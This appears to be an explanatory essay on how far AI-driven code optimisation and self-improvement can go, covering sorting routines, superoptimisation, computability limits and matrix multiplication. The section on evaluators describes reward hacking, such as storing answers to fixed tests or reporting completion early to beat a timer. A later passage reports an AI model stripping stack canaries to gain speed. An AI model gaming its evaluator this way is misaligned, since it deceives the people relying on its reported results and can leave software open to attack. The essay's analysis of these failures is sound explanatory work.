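# How far self-improving AI could find better algorithms by optimising code and compressing models

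## Programs, algorithms and self-improvement

Program optimisation means changing a program so that it does the same job with less time, memory or energy. Programmers have done it by hand since the first computers, and compilers, which translate human-readable code into processor instructions, have automated part of the work for decades. Large language models now do it too, by reading a program, proposing a faster version and running it to see whether it works. Some of the programs they rewrite are used to train and run AI systems, so an AI system that speeds up its own training code has, in a small way, improved itself. How far this can go depends partly on what the system changes and partly on whether one gain makes the next easier to find.

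### Code, algorithms and parameters

An algorithm is a method, such as long multiplication. Code is the written instructions for carrying out a method on a particular machine. A programmer can improve the code by making it perform the same steps with less waste, or improve the algorithm by replacing the steps, usually with fewer.

Trained AI models are another target for optimisation. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts until the outputs become useful. Engineers don't write these numbers by hand and can't edit them as they would a line of code. They can still make a network smaller or reduce the computation it needs through model compression, for instance by storing each number with fewer digits or deleting the numbers that matter least. Ordinary optimisation has to keep a program's results correct, so a faster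 payroll program must still pay everyone the right amount. Compression slightly changes a model's answers, and an engineer has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

Better code and better algorithms can be hard to tell apart. The essay *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a matrix calculation that ran more than 3,000 times faster after a change of software, and attributes the gain to a compiled language and methods that make good use of the processor's fast memory. According to the essay, much of what people call algorithmic progress has come from compilers and database software that make inefficient code efficient. The distinction still matters because the two kinds of improvement reach their limits in different ways.

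### Constant-factor and asymptotic gains

Suppose a company wants to find duplicates in a list of *n* customer records. The obvious method compares every record with every other, which takes about *n*²/2 steps. Another method goes through the list once and looks up each record in an index. Say that the index is complicated to maintain, so this method takes 50 steps per record, or 50*n* in all. A third option is to keep the obvious method and have a good programmer make its code ten times faster.

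| Records | Every pair | Every pair, with code ten times faster | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 500 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 50 billion | 50 million |

The programmer's work is a constant-factor gain, a speedup by a roughly fixed multiple, here ten, whatever the size of the list. The index is an asymptotic gain, a saving that grows without limit as the input grows. It is much slower on ten records but 10,000 times faster on a million. It also leaves little room for a further gain of the same kind, because any method has to read every record at least once and so needs at least *n* steps. A proof that no method in a stated class can use fewer than a given number of steps is called a lower bound.

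On real inputs, the constant factor often determines which algorithm is faster. The schoolbook way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or grids of numbers, takes *n*³ multiplications, while Volker Strassen's method takes about *n*^2.81. Yet when *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* timed a plain Python version of Strassen's method against NumPy, a heavily tuned numerical library, NumPy was faster by orders of magnitude. A hybrid of the two beat NumPy on large matrices of whole numbers.

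### How much room there is in ordinary code

The best-known illustration of constant-factor gains comes from a 2020 article in *Science* by Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues, "There's plenty of room at the Top". They argued that transistors cannot shrink much further, so future speed will have to come from software, algorithms and hardware design. Their example was a matrix multiplication in four lines of Python. According to Mytton's summary of the article, *Paper notes*, translating the code into C made it 47 times faster, and the whole series of rewrites made it 62,806 times faster.

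Tao Schardl, one of the article's co-authors, has taught a version of the same example at MIT. His timings in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) show what each rewrite contributed, though they come from a separate set of runs and end at a slightly lower total. The matrices have 4,096 rows and columns.

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Speedup over Python | Share of the machine's peak speed |
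|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,041.67 | 1 | under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387.32 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,155.77 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Reordering the loops | 177.68 | 118 | 0.093% |
| Compiler optimisation settings | 54.63 | 385 | 0.3% |
| Parallel loops | 3.04 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions, added by the compiler | 0.70 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions, written by hand | 0.39 | 53,292 | 41.7% |

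Chen's (2025) lecture slides, *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, explain the early stages. Python is slow because an interpreter reads and decodes each statement every time it runs, while a C compiler translates the program into machine instructions once, in advance. The calculation consists of three nested loops, and a programmer can reorder them without changing the answer. The order affects speed because a processor fetches memory in contiguous blocks and holds them in a small, fast store called a cache. A good order uses the data in each block while it is still in the cache. In the C version, the better order cut the share of memory accesses that missed the cache from 7.7% to 1.0%, and the running time fell from 19 minutes to three.

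The later stages fit the program to the rest of the machine. Parallel loops spread the work over its 18 processor cores. Divide-and-conquer cuts the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the cache, and vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

Every version in the table performs the same 137 billion additions and multiplications. The running time fell from six hours to less than half a second because the later versions use the hardware more efficiently. The last version runs at 41.7% of the machine's theoretical peak, so no rewrite that keeps the same arithmetic can gain more than another factor of 2.4 on that hardware. Further gains would require a method with fewer operations or a better machine. Strassen's method would reduce the number of multiplications by at most a factor of about five at this size, and by more for larger matrices.

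New hardware reopens the gap between a program's speed and the machine's peak. When Schardl moved the divide-and-conquer version to a newer machine with more than five times the peak speed, it ran only about a fifth faster and used 2.7% of that peak. Rewriting the vector code by hand then made it 21 times faster. This example fits the prediction in the *Science* article that gains from software would be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

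A speedup figure therefore depends as much on the starting program as on the skill of whoever rewrote it. Plain Python is close to the slowest starting point for this task. Programs that specialists have worked on for years have less room for speedup. In a collection of software speedups, Gwern summarises a 2020 comparison of SAT solvers, which search for a way to make a logical formula true. Their performance had risen about 2.5-fold since 2000, far less than 60,000-fold, with software contributing slightly more than hardware.

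### Generate, test and keep

An expert made the rewrites in the table by reasoning about the machine, whereas AI systems mostly use trial and error. A language model changes a program, an automatic test called the evaluator checks and scores the new version, and the system keeps it if it beats what it already has. The cycle then repeats, starting from the versions the system kept. This procedure is called evolutionary code search when the system maintains a pool of programs and repeatedly alters the best ones.

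The loop needs an evaluator, because a plausible change may be wrong and a correct change may be slower. Even experts have trouble predicting speed, so it has to be measured. Schardl describes a new version of the matrix code that needed slightly fewer instructions than another version and half as many loads from the nearest cache, but took 0.063 seconds instead of 0.052. The new version relied on instructions that rearrange numbers within the processor, and that chip could run them only on a single unit that was already busy with arithmetic.

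For matrix multiplication, an evaluator might run each candidate on some matrices, reject any whose results differ from those of a trusted program, and time the rest. This check can miss errors because it covers a finite sample of inputs, and no general procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output. The timing can also mislead. In the original lecture example, each test run performed a single multiplication, and the hand-written code narrowly beat Intel's own library, at 0.39 seconds to 0.41. Schardl later noticed that the first call to the library is slower than later ones. Over repeated calls the library took about 0.30 seconds, which reversed the ranking.

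Nobody was trying to exploit that flaw, but a search through thousands of candidates will tend to find such flaws and build on them. The result is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the designers wanted it to measure. If the evaluator always uses the same two matrices, a program can store the answer and return it. If the clock stops when the program reports that it has finished, the program can report early and complete the work afterwards. The language model need not intend any of this, because the loop keeps whatever scores best, and a stored answer scores better than any real multiplication. Fresh random inputs and a separate final check prevent the cruder tricks, but the designers have to think of each loophole or find it in the results.

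The evaluator therefore limits progress as much as the model that proposes the changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey by Wen and colleagues, lists the quality of feedback and independent validation among the central constraints on systems that improve themselves. Speed is comparatively easy to score, since this mostly requires a clock and a trusted program to compare results against. It is much harder to test whether a change has made an AI system a better researcher.

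### Amdahl's law

Even a real speedup may not matter much to the task as a whole. Suppose that one part of a task takes a fraction *f* of the running time, and somebody makes that part *s* times faster. The rest of the task still takes 1 − *f* of the old time, and the improved part now takes *f*/*s*. The whole task therefore speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Amdahl's law, which ShanghaiTech's computer architecture slides (2020) call "heartbreaking", limits how much a program speeds up when only one part of it gets faster. If a part takes 20% of the running time and becomes ten times faster, the whole program becomes about 1.22 times faster. Even if that part became infinitely fast, the whole program would be only 1.25 times faster.

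The law also explains why repeated work on the same part speeds up a program less each time. If a part takes up half the running time, making it ten times faster makes the whole program 1.8 times faster, and the part then takes up only about 9% of the remaining time. A second tenfold speedup, which may be just as hard to find, makes the whole program only a further 1.09 times faster or so.

The formula also applies outside computing. If an AI project spends 40% of its time waiting for training runs, and better code makes those runs twice as fast, the project finishes 1.25 times as fast, provided that people don't use the time saved to run more experiments. The rest of the work, which may include choosing experiments or working out what the results mean, then takes up 75% of the project's time, up from 60%.

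### Self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

A system improves itself when it changes itself in a way that makes it better at something. This self-improvement is recursive only if the change also makes the system better at producing its next improvement. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 article by the AI company Anthropic, applies the term in its full sense to systems that could build their own successors. Wen and colleagues stress that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement.

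An optimising compiler shows the difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, used this example in a 2008 essay, *...Recursion, Magic*. Such a compiler translates a program into machine instructions and makes it faster without changing what it does. A compiler is itself a program, so running it on its own source code produces a faster compiler. But the faster compiler follows the same rules, so running it on the same source code produces the same output, only sooner. In Yudkowsky's words, the compiler's improvements to itself "do not improve its ability to improve itself".

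He then raises an exception, a compiler that searches for possible speedups until it runs out of time. A faster version would get through more of the search and might find speedups that the slower one had missed. He assumes, for simplicity, that the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster and that each later gain is a fifth of the one before. The total speedup then goes from 20% to 24%, then 24.8%, and levels off at 25%. Under this assumption, each gain helps to produce the next, but improvement still nearly stops after a few passes.

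In a follow-up essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compares the ordinary self-optimising compiler to someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single $10,000 bond and spends the $500 that it pays each year. The bond raises the person's income once, but compound growth would require them to keep reinvesting the payments. In the discussion below the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that "recursive" could mean either growth that accelerates or merely a loop in which each factor encourages the next. Such a loop need not accelerate, as the time-limited compiler shows. Recursive self-improvement here means the loop, and only evidence about the size of successive gains can show whether it accelerates.

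The compiler argument also applies only to compilers with a fixed set of optimisation rules. A language model that edits a compiler's source can add a rule, and the next pass may well produce something new.

Letting a program change its own rules does not guarantee progress either. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that applied heuristics, or rules of thumb, to problems ranging from circuit design to a war game about space fleets. Some of its heuristics proposed new heuristics, and it could revise those too. It became champion at the war game without having played a human before. But according to Yudkowsky, its changes to itself did not lead to enough further changes, and it stalled even with Lenat pruning its heuristics by hand.

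## Sorting routines and what can be proved about the best program

The smallest programs that AI systems have improved are a few dozen processor instructions long. At that size, a computer can sometimes search every possible program, so researchers can prove that a routine is the best of its kind. Routines that sort three, four or five numbers are a well-studied example.

### Searching for the shortest program

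Superoptimisation means searching directly for the best program, whereas a compiler improves code by applying rules that don't guarantee the best result. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a tool that takes a short piece of machine code and generates every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until it finds one that computes the same function. Because it tries the sequences in order of length, the first match is the shortest.

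One of Massalin's examples is a function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A compiler of the time used nine instructions for it, and clever programmers could manage six. The search found a version with four that contains no comparisons or jumps:

1. Double the number, which pushes its sign into the carry flag, a single bit that the processor keeps after arithmetic.
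2. Subtract a second register and the carry from that register, which leaves −1 if the number was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the first register, which sets the carry unless the number was zero.
4. Double the second register and add the carry. The result is −2 + 1, 0 + 0 or 0 + 1.

Most of the work went into checking candidates. Massalin's first version compared the logical formulas of two programs and checked about 40 candidates a second, which was enough for programs of up to three instructions. The later version ran each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs. Nearly all wrong programs fail such a test at once, so it could check 50,000 a second. Massalin then inspected the surviving programs by hand and had not yet found an incorrect one. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length, and programs of 12 instructions took several hours. Granlund and Kenner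 (1992) later applied the technique to a widely used compiler in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*.

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up the guarantee of finding the shortest program so that they could handle longer ones. Their system, STOKE, makes random changes to a program and scores each version by combining a penalty for wrong output with an estimate of the running time. The penalty counts the wrong bits in the output, so a program that is almost right gets partial credit. STOKE always keeps a change that lowers the score. It sometimes keeps one that raises the score, with a probability that falls as the increase grows, so that the search can pass through worse programs on the way to better ones.

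STOKE runs candidate programs on test inputs during its search and sends only the promising ones to a formal checker, which can handle fewer than 100 programs a second. On a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a cryptography library, it found code 1.6 times faster than the output of gcc, a standard compiler, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. STOKE's code used a single instruction for the whole multiplication, while gcc's performed four multiplications and combined the results. STOKE could only handle programs without loops.

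### AlphaDev and the instruction it saved

Software libraries usually sort a long list by splitting it into smaller parts, and they use short, specialised routines to sort groups of a few items. A common design is the sorting network, a fixed series of steps that each compare two values and swap them if they are in the wrong order. On the x86 processors found in most PCs, each step takes four instructions: one copies a value to a spare register, one compares the two values, and two conditional moves swap them if needed. Sorting three items takes three steps, or 12 instructions. Loading the three values from memory and storing them again brings the total to 18.

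A network built this way has no branches, which are points where the processor has to predict which instructions come next. A wrong prediction wastes the work the processor has already started.

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev searches for sorting routines by playing a game in which each move adds one instruction to a program (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*). AlphaDev receives the program so far and the contents of registers and memory after it has run on a set of test inputs. It earns rewards for correct output and for a short or fast program. Its learning method comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how promising the position is, a tree search explores possible later moves, and the finished games provide training data for the network.

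AlphaDev sorted three items in 17 instructions instead of 18 and five items in 42 instead of 46. For four items, it matched the existing count of 28.

To sort three values A, B and C, the standard network first orders B and C so that B is no larger than C. It then computes the smallest value as min(A, B, C), although min(A, B) would now give the same answer. AlphaDev found a shorter sequence that takes advantage of this.

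The instruction AlphaDev saved was a copy between registers. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) counted the instructions of each type in several routines. AlphaDev's has three comparisons, six conditional moves and eight ordinary moves, while a standard network has nine ordinary moves and the same number of everything else. Copies are among the instructions whose removal saves the least. According to Ullrich and Hack, a modern processor copies by relabelling registers, so the instruction occupies no arithmetic unit, though it still takes up some cache space and decoding capacity.

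### Speedups on short and long lists

The developers of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, added AlphaDev's routines to LLVM's standard C++ library. The supplement to Mankowitz and colleagues' paper compares the library's speed before and after the change. The table gives the change in running time, so a negative number means faster sorting.

| Items in the list | Intel Skylake, 32-bit integers | ARMv8, 32-bit integers | AMD Zen 2, 32-bit integers | Intel Skylake, floating-point numbers |
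|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −55.2% | −51.0% | −60.2% | −60.7% |
| 4 | −63.9% | −57.5% | −69.9% | −69.2% |
| 5 | −70.9% | −61.0% | −69.7% | −71.1% |
| 16 | −9.1% | −4.6% | −2.7% | +2.1% |
| 1,024 | −2.8% | −2.6% | −0.7% | +0.5% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | no significant change | +1.2% |

The gains on very short lists are large, up to about 3.4 times the old speed for five integers on the Intel chip. They shrink to a percent or two on long lists, and floating-point numbers on that chip sort slightly more slowly than before. Amdahl's law explains most of this pattern. On the ARM chip, cutting the time of the short routines by about 60% saves 1.7% overall, so those routines originally took up only about 3% of the total time.

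Even the large gains on short lists seem to come mostly from removing branches rather than from the saved instruction. The old library code used branches, and the new code doesn't. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both changes, but AlphaDev's routine for four items is no shorter than the standard network, and sorting four items still became 58% to 70% faster by the table's measure.

Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had already used sorting networks for the short lists inside a larger sort in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015). They found no real advantage in the number of comparisons and swaps, but significant speedups from conditional moves and from instructions that the processor can run at the same time. Ullrich and Hack later timed an ordinary C++ routine that swaps local variables, which the compiler turned into 18 instructions without branches.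 It took 6.6 milliseconds on their benchmark, compared with 6.7 for AlphaDev's routine and 27.7 for a version with branches.

### Which routines are the shortest

Mankowitz and colleagues also said they had proved by brute force that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort3", their name for the three-item routine. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, replied with two shorter programs. The first has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The second has 15 instructions and no branches. It combines the results of three comparisons into one number, then looks that number up in a small table to find where each item belongs.

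Both sides were right about different sets of programs. Ullrich and Hack confirmed the minimum of 17 for programs that use only moves, comparisons and conditional moves, which they presume is the set DeepMind searched. Neri's programs use other instructions. The original claim did not specify which programs its lower bound covered.

Ullrich and Hack found their routines without machine learning. Their search builds programs one instruction at a time and runs each partial program on every possible ordering of the items. It discards partial programs that have overwritten one of the items or can't finish within the length limit, and merges those that leave the registers in the same state. In its fastest setting, it found a three-item routine in 97 milliseconds, compared with about six minutes for AlphaDev. A five-item routine took 11 minutes, compared with about 17 hours. The search ran on what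 they describe as a standard notebook computer, and AlphaDev ran on Google's specialised AI chips. The AlphaDev times are those DeepMind reported, because its code was not public. The search also relies on pruning rules that Ullrich and Hack designed specifically for sorting.

There are 5,602 shortest three-item routines in this class. They all have the same number of instructions, but the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds on the benchmark and the slowest took 10.9. For four items, a two-week search showed that no routine is shorter than the standard network, so AlphaDev could not have found a shorter one with these instructions.

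Ullrich and Hack found a faster three-item routine by using different x86 instructions, which return the smaller or larger of two values directly. It took 4.57 milliseconds, about a fifth less than the best of the 5,602.

Instruction count is a worse guide to speed once a program has branches. Mankowitz and colleagues measured an almost perfect correlation between length and running time for branch-free sorting routines. For routines that accept lists of up to five items and therefore need branches, the correlation was −0.68, so longer programs tended to be faster. On a programming-contest problem, AlphaDev's 29-instruction solution was 12% faster than a human's 13-instruction one because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions.

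### Language models and assembly code

Language models can propose changes to much longer programs than exhaustive search can cover. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,072 assembly programs from programming-contest submissions, averaging 130 lines and often containing loops. gcc had already optimised them at its highest setting. The best of the 23 existing models tested, Claude Opus 4, produced code that passed all the tests for 51.5% of the problems. Its average speedup was 1.43, counting every failure as a speedup of 1 because a user could keep the original.

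Wei and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, with seven billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The reward was zero if the new program failed any test and equal to the speedup otherwise. The share of programs that passed rose from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup rose from 1.10× to 1.46×. Taking the best of eight attempts at each problem raised the average speedup to 1.93×. The model still depended on the compiler. When it received only the C source code, without gcc's assembly, none of its output compiled.

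The evidence that these faster programs are correct comes from tests, because existing tools for proving assembly programs equivalent could not handle the loops and branches in the collection. The tests covered 96.2% of the lines, but a wrong program can still pass them. Such tests would also never reveal some effects of the changes. Wei and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4's changes included removing stack canaries, values that a compiler places in memory so that a program can detect when an attacker has overwritten part of it. Without them, the program does less work and gives the same answers on ordinary inputs, but it is easier to attack.

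### Why three items need three comparisons

AlphaDev reduced the number of instructions but not the number of comparisons. It could not have done so, as a short argument shows.

Suppose that a method sorts *n* different items and learns about their order only by comparing two at a time. The items can arrive in *n*! orders, where *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so *k* comparisons can produce at most 2^*k* different sequences of outcomes. If two starting orders produced the same sequence, the method would rearrange both in the same way and get at least one of them wrong. So 2^*k* must be at least *n*!, which means that

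*k* ≥ log₂(*n*!).

Three items can arrive in six orders. Two comparisons can distinguish at most four of them, so some inputs need a third comparison. The standard network for three items already makes exactly three comparisons, and so do AlphaDev's routine and Neri's 15-instruction version.

The bound also shows that sorting long lists can't take many fewer comparisons than it does now. For large *n*, log₂(*n*!) is close to *n* log₂ *n* − 1.44*n*, or about 18.5 million comparisons for a million items. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, needs at most 18.95 million. A perfect method could therefore save no more than about 2.5% of its comparisons in the worst case. Any larger improvement has to come from making each step faster, for example by using memory better or mispredicting fewer branches.

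An AI-assisted search can still improve a method that is further from the bound. Shellsort compares items a certain distance apart in the list, then repeats this with smaller and smaller gaps, and its speed depends on the gaps chosen. *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort* (2026) reports a sequence, found with the help of reinforcement learning, that improves on a growth rate of *n*^(4/3). The aim was a formula for lists of any length, so this gain is asymptotic, unlike AlphaDev's. But Shellsort also works by comparing pairs, so the same bound applies to it.

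The bound does not apply to methods that use information other than comparisons. Radix sort groups numbers by their digits and never compares two numbers. For numbers with a fixed number of digits, its running time is proportional to *n*. Sorting is unusual in having such a simple and tight bound, and useful lower bounds are much harder to prove for many other problems, including matrix multiplication.

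### No perfect optimiser

Exhaustive search could settle which program was best for sorting three items because the programs were short, had no loops and needed testing on only a few inputs. Computability theory, which studies what programs can and can't compute, shows that no tool can find the best version of every program. Its theorems apply to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but usually far too many to check them all.

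A perfect size optimiser, which turns any program into the shortest program that behaves in the same way, would solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it eventually stops. A programmer can make any program silent, so that it takes no input and prints nothing, by building its input into the code and deleting its print commands, without changing whether it stops. The optimiser would reduce a silent program that eventually stops to one that stops immediately, and a silent program that never stops to the shortest endless loop, such as a single instruction that jumps back to itself. Anyone could then tell from the optimiser's output whether the original program stops.

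Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always work out whether another program will stop on a given input. If a program H could, somebody could write a program D that reads another program's text and uses H to work out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it stops if H predicts that it won't and runs forever if H predicts that it will. H is wrong either way, so neither H nor the perfect optimiser can exist. A similar argument shows that no program can always find the shortest description of a piece of data.

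This implies what compiler writers call the "full employment theorem", which states that for every optimising compiler there is a better one. No correct optimiser is perfect, so each one fails to shorten some program P as far as possible. It can be improved by adding a rule that outputs a shorter version of P when the input is P, and otherwise does the same as before. The new optimiser is better on P and no worse on anything else. The same step can then be applied to the new optimiser, and so on without end.

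The theorem does not guarantee that the improvements will be useful, since each one may help only a single program that nobody uses. In practice, developers keep finding useful optimisations that compilers lack. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) uses 19 real examples from LLVM to test whether AI agents can add the missing rules to the compiler. Each added rule improves every program containing the pattern it targets, whereas a superoptimiser usually improves one piece of code at a time.

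### Rice's theorem and the evaluator

Checking programs runs into the same obstacle as optimising them. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property concerns what a program computes, and only some programs have it, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 20 instructions.

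A perfect checker for whether programs sort every list correctly would contradict Turing's result, because it could be used to find out whether any silent program P stops. The test uses a new program Q that first runs P and then sorts its input with merge sort. Q sorts every list correctly if P stops, but never reaches the sorting step if P runs forever, so the checker's verdict on Q would show whether P stops. The general proof replaces merge sort with any program that has the property in question. If an endless loop has that property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.

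Therefore, no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. If one existed, we could use it to compare Q with ordinary merge sort and again find out whether P stops. An evaluator for all programs must therefore sometimes accept a wrong program, reject a correct one or fail to decide.

A complete check may be possible for a restricted class of programs. The sorting routines that Ullrich and Hack studied contain no loops and no fixed numbers, so they can only compare the inputs and move them around. A routine of this type that correctly sorts every ordering of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 will therefore sort any three numbers. Six tests are enough to prove a three-item routine correct, and 24 are enough for four items. The restriction excludes programs like Neri's, which uses a loop or lookup table.

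### Problems with no fastest program

A further difficulty for a perfect speed optimiser is that some problems have no fastest program, as Manuel Blum proved in 1967. His speedup theorem states that for any computable speedup, however large, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by one that is faster by at least that amount on all but finitely many inputs. If the speedup is exponential, a program that takes *t* steps can be replaced by one that takes about log₂ *t* steps, and this can be repeated indefinitely.

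Blum constructed such problems by making quick programs fail. He numbered all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and defined the correct answers one input at a time. For input *n*, he gave each of the first *n* programs a time limit, generous for programs early in the list and tighter for later ones. If a program answered within its limit, he defined the correct answer to be something else and crossed that program off. A program that always gives the right answer is never crossed off, so it must exceed its limit on almost every input.

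Calculating the answers means repeating this process, and the early programs take the longest to simulate because they have the highest limits. A faster method skips simulating the first 100 programs by using a built-in list of which ones get crossed off and when. A list covering the first 1,000 would make it faster still. With suitable limits, the saving is at least as large as the speedup Blum set out to achieve.

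For each such method, the list is finite, so the faster program exists. But finding the list is hard, because it requires knowing which programs will never be crossed off. Blum later proved that no single procedure can turn every program for such a problem into a significantly faster one, even though a faster one always exists.

Blum's problems are artificial, and the theorem does not show that everyday problems behave like this. Comparison sorting doesn't, since merge sort is already within 2.5% of the minimum number of comparisons for a million items.

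### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a method that is in one sense unbeatable for another large group of problems. These are problems whose answers are quick to check, even if they are hard to find, such as factoring a large number. His universal search runs every possible program at once, gives shorter programs a larger share of the time and checks their outputs. It stops at the first correct answer.

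If the best program for the problem is *L* bits long and takes *t* steps, Levin's search gives it roughly 1/2^*L* of the total time, so the search finishes after about 2^*L* × *t* steps, plus the time for checking answers. The factor 2^*L* depends on the program, not on the size of the input. Levin's search is therefore asymptotically as fast as the best program, even if nobody knows what that program is. Blum's theorem does not contradict this, because the answers to his problems cannot be checked quickly.

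The constant makes the method useless in practice. A 40-byte program is tiny, but it has 320 bits, and 2^320 is about 10^96. If the best program were this size and took one second, a universal search on the same computer would take vastly longer than the age of the universe.

Practical searches differ mainly in how they cut this number down. Ullrich and Hack allowed only four types of instruction and four registers, which leaves about 10^20 possible programs of 11 instructions for sorting three items. Their pruning rules reduced the number of programs the search had to visit to about 7,000. AlphaDev learned which instructions to try first. Across its sorting tasks it explored at most 12 million programs, while a version of STOKE's random search that DeepMind adapted for comparison explored up to 31 trillion. In some cases, starting from a nearly optimal program helped even more, and the random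 search then produced competitive branch-free routines using less computation than AlphaDev.

### Proving a particular change correct

Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a method that can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, but it may still be possible to improve a particular program and prove that the new version is equivalent. An engineer or an AI system can keep only the changes they can prove correct. STOKE already did this for short programs without loops, and recent language models can write proofs for longer programs.

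Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, had AI agents rewrite functions in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Each agent had to supply a faster function and a proof that it returns the same result as the original on every input. An agent can't meet this standard by storing the answers to known test cases, a common form of reward hacking. Lean only has to check each step of the finished proof, which is routine, so it doesn't need a general way to decide whether two programs are equivalent.

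One function finds the longest increasing sequence that can be left after deleting some numbers from a list. The original tries both keeping and skipping each number, so its running time can double with every number added to the list. An agent replaced this with a table of intermediate results and proved that both versions always return the same result. The agents found faster versions, with proofs, for 156 of 189 functions. The geometric mean speedup was 1.85 times, but the median was 1.12, so a minority of large gains, such as the one for the sequence function, account for much of the average.

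Complete applications improved less. Ye and colleagues used agents to translate 17 programs from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, and other agents then produced 92 faster functions with proofs. These changes sped up 47 of 51 test scenarios, with an average speedup of 1.12. Only 15 of the 92 functions were faster than their counterparts in the original language. The proofs also start from the Lean translation, which was tested but not proved to match the original program.

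Proving that a faster program is correct can be harder than finding it. Ye and colleagues note that a rewrite may be fast and correct but too difficult for an agent to prove in the time it has. They also left out functions that read files or call outside code, because Lean has no definition of what those operations do. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models and compilers, describes formal verification of every transformation at scale as resource-intensive and still an open problem.

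## Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform

The best sorting methods already make almost as few comparisons as any method can. For matrix multiplication, a wide gap remained between the fastest known method and the best lower bound until autumn 2026, when OpenAI's models closed it by finding a faster method and proving a higher lower bound. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, so a better algorithm could in principle make them much more efficient.

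### Strassen's seven products

Suppose that one 2-by-2 matrix has the rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) and another has the rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*). Their product has four entries: *ae* + *bg*, *af* + *bh*, *ce* + *dg* and *cf* + *dh*. The school method computes these directly, with eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- *p*₁ = (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*)
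- *p*₂ = (*c* + *d*)*e*
- *p*₃ = *a*(*f* − *h*)
- *p*₄ = *d*(*g* − *e*)
- *p*₅ = (*a* + *b*)*h*
- *p*₆ = (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*)
- *p*₇ = (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*)

The four entries are then *p*₁ + *p*₄ − *p*₅ + *p*₇, *p*₃ + *p*₅, *p*₂ + *p*₄ and *p*₁ − *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₆. For example, the second expands to *af* − *ah* + *ah* + *bh*, which simplifies to *af* + *bh*.

The formulas aren't worth using on single numbers, because they save one multiplication but need 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. They become useful when the letters stand for blocks of a larger matrix, because multiplying large blocks takes far more work than adding them. Multiplying two 500-by-500 blocks by the school method takes 125 million multiplications, while adding them takes 250,000 additions. The formulas still hold for blocks because they never swap the order of two factors, and *XY* and *YX* are usually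 different when *X* and *Y* are matrices.

Each of the seven block products is itself a matrix multiplication, so the same trick works on it too. *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024) writes this as a rule for the number of operations *T*(*M*) on matrices with *M* rows:

*T*(*M*) ≤ 7*T*(*M*/2) + O(*M*²),

where the last term covers the additions and grows in proportion to *M*². A matrix with *n* rows can be halved log₂ *n* times before the blocks are single numbers, which leads to 7^(log₂ *n*) multiplications. This equals *n*^(log₂ 7), or about *n*^2.81. For 1,024 rows, the total falls from 1.07 billion multiplications to 282 million.

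No method can multiply 2-by-2 matrices with six products, so further progress has to start from larger matrices. If a method multiplies *v*-by-*v* matrices with *r* products, without swapping the order of any factors, the same recursion gives the exponent log_*v* *r*. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest value that such methods can get arbitrarily close to.

### The 4-by-4 case

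Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 products. Two AI systems from Google DeepMind later found methods that use fewer products.

| Method | Products | Exponent | Numbers it works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | 3 | all |
| Strassen (1969) | 49 | 2.807 | all |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | 2.777 | binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | 2.792 | complex numbers |

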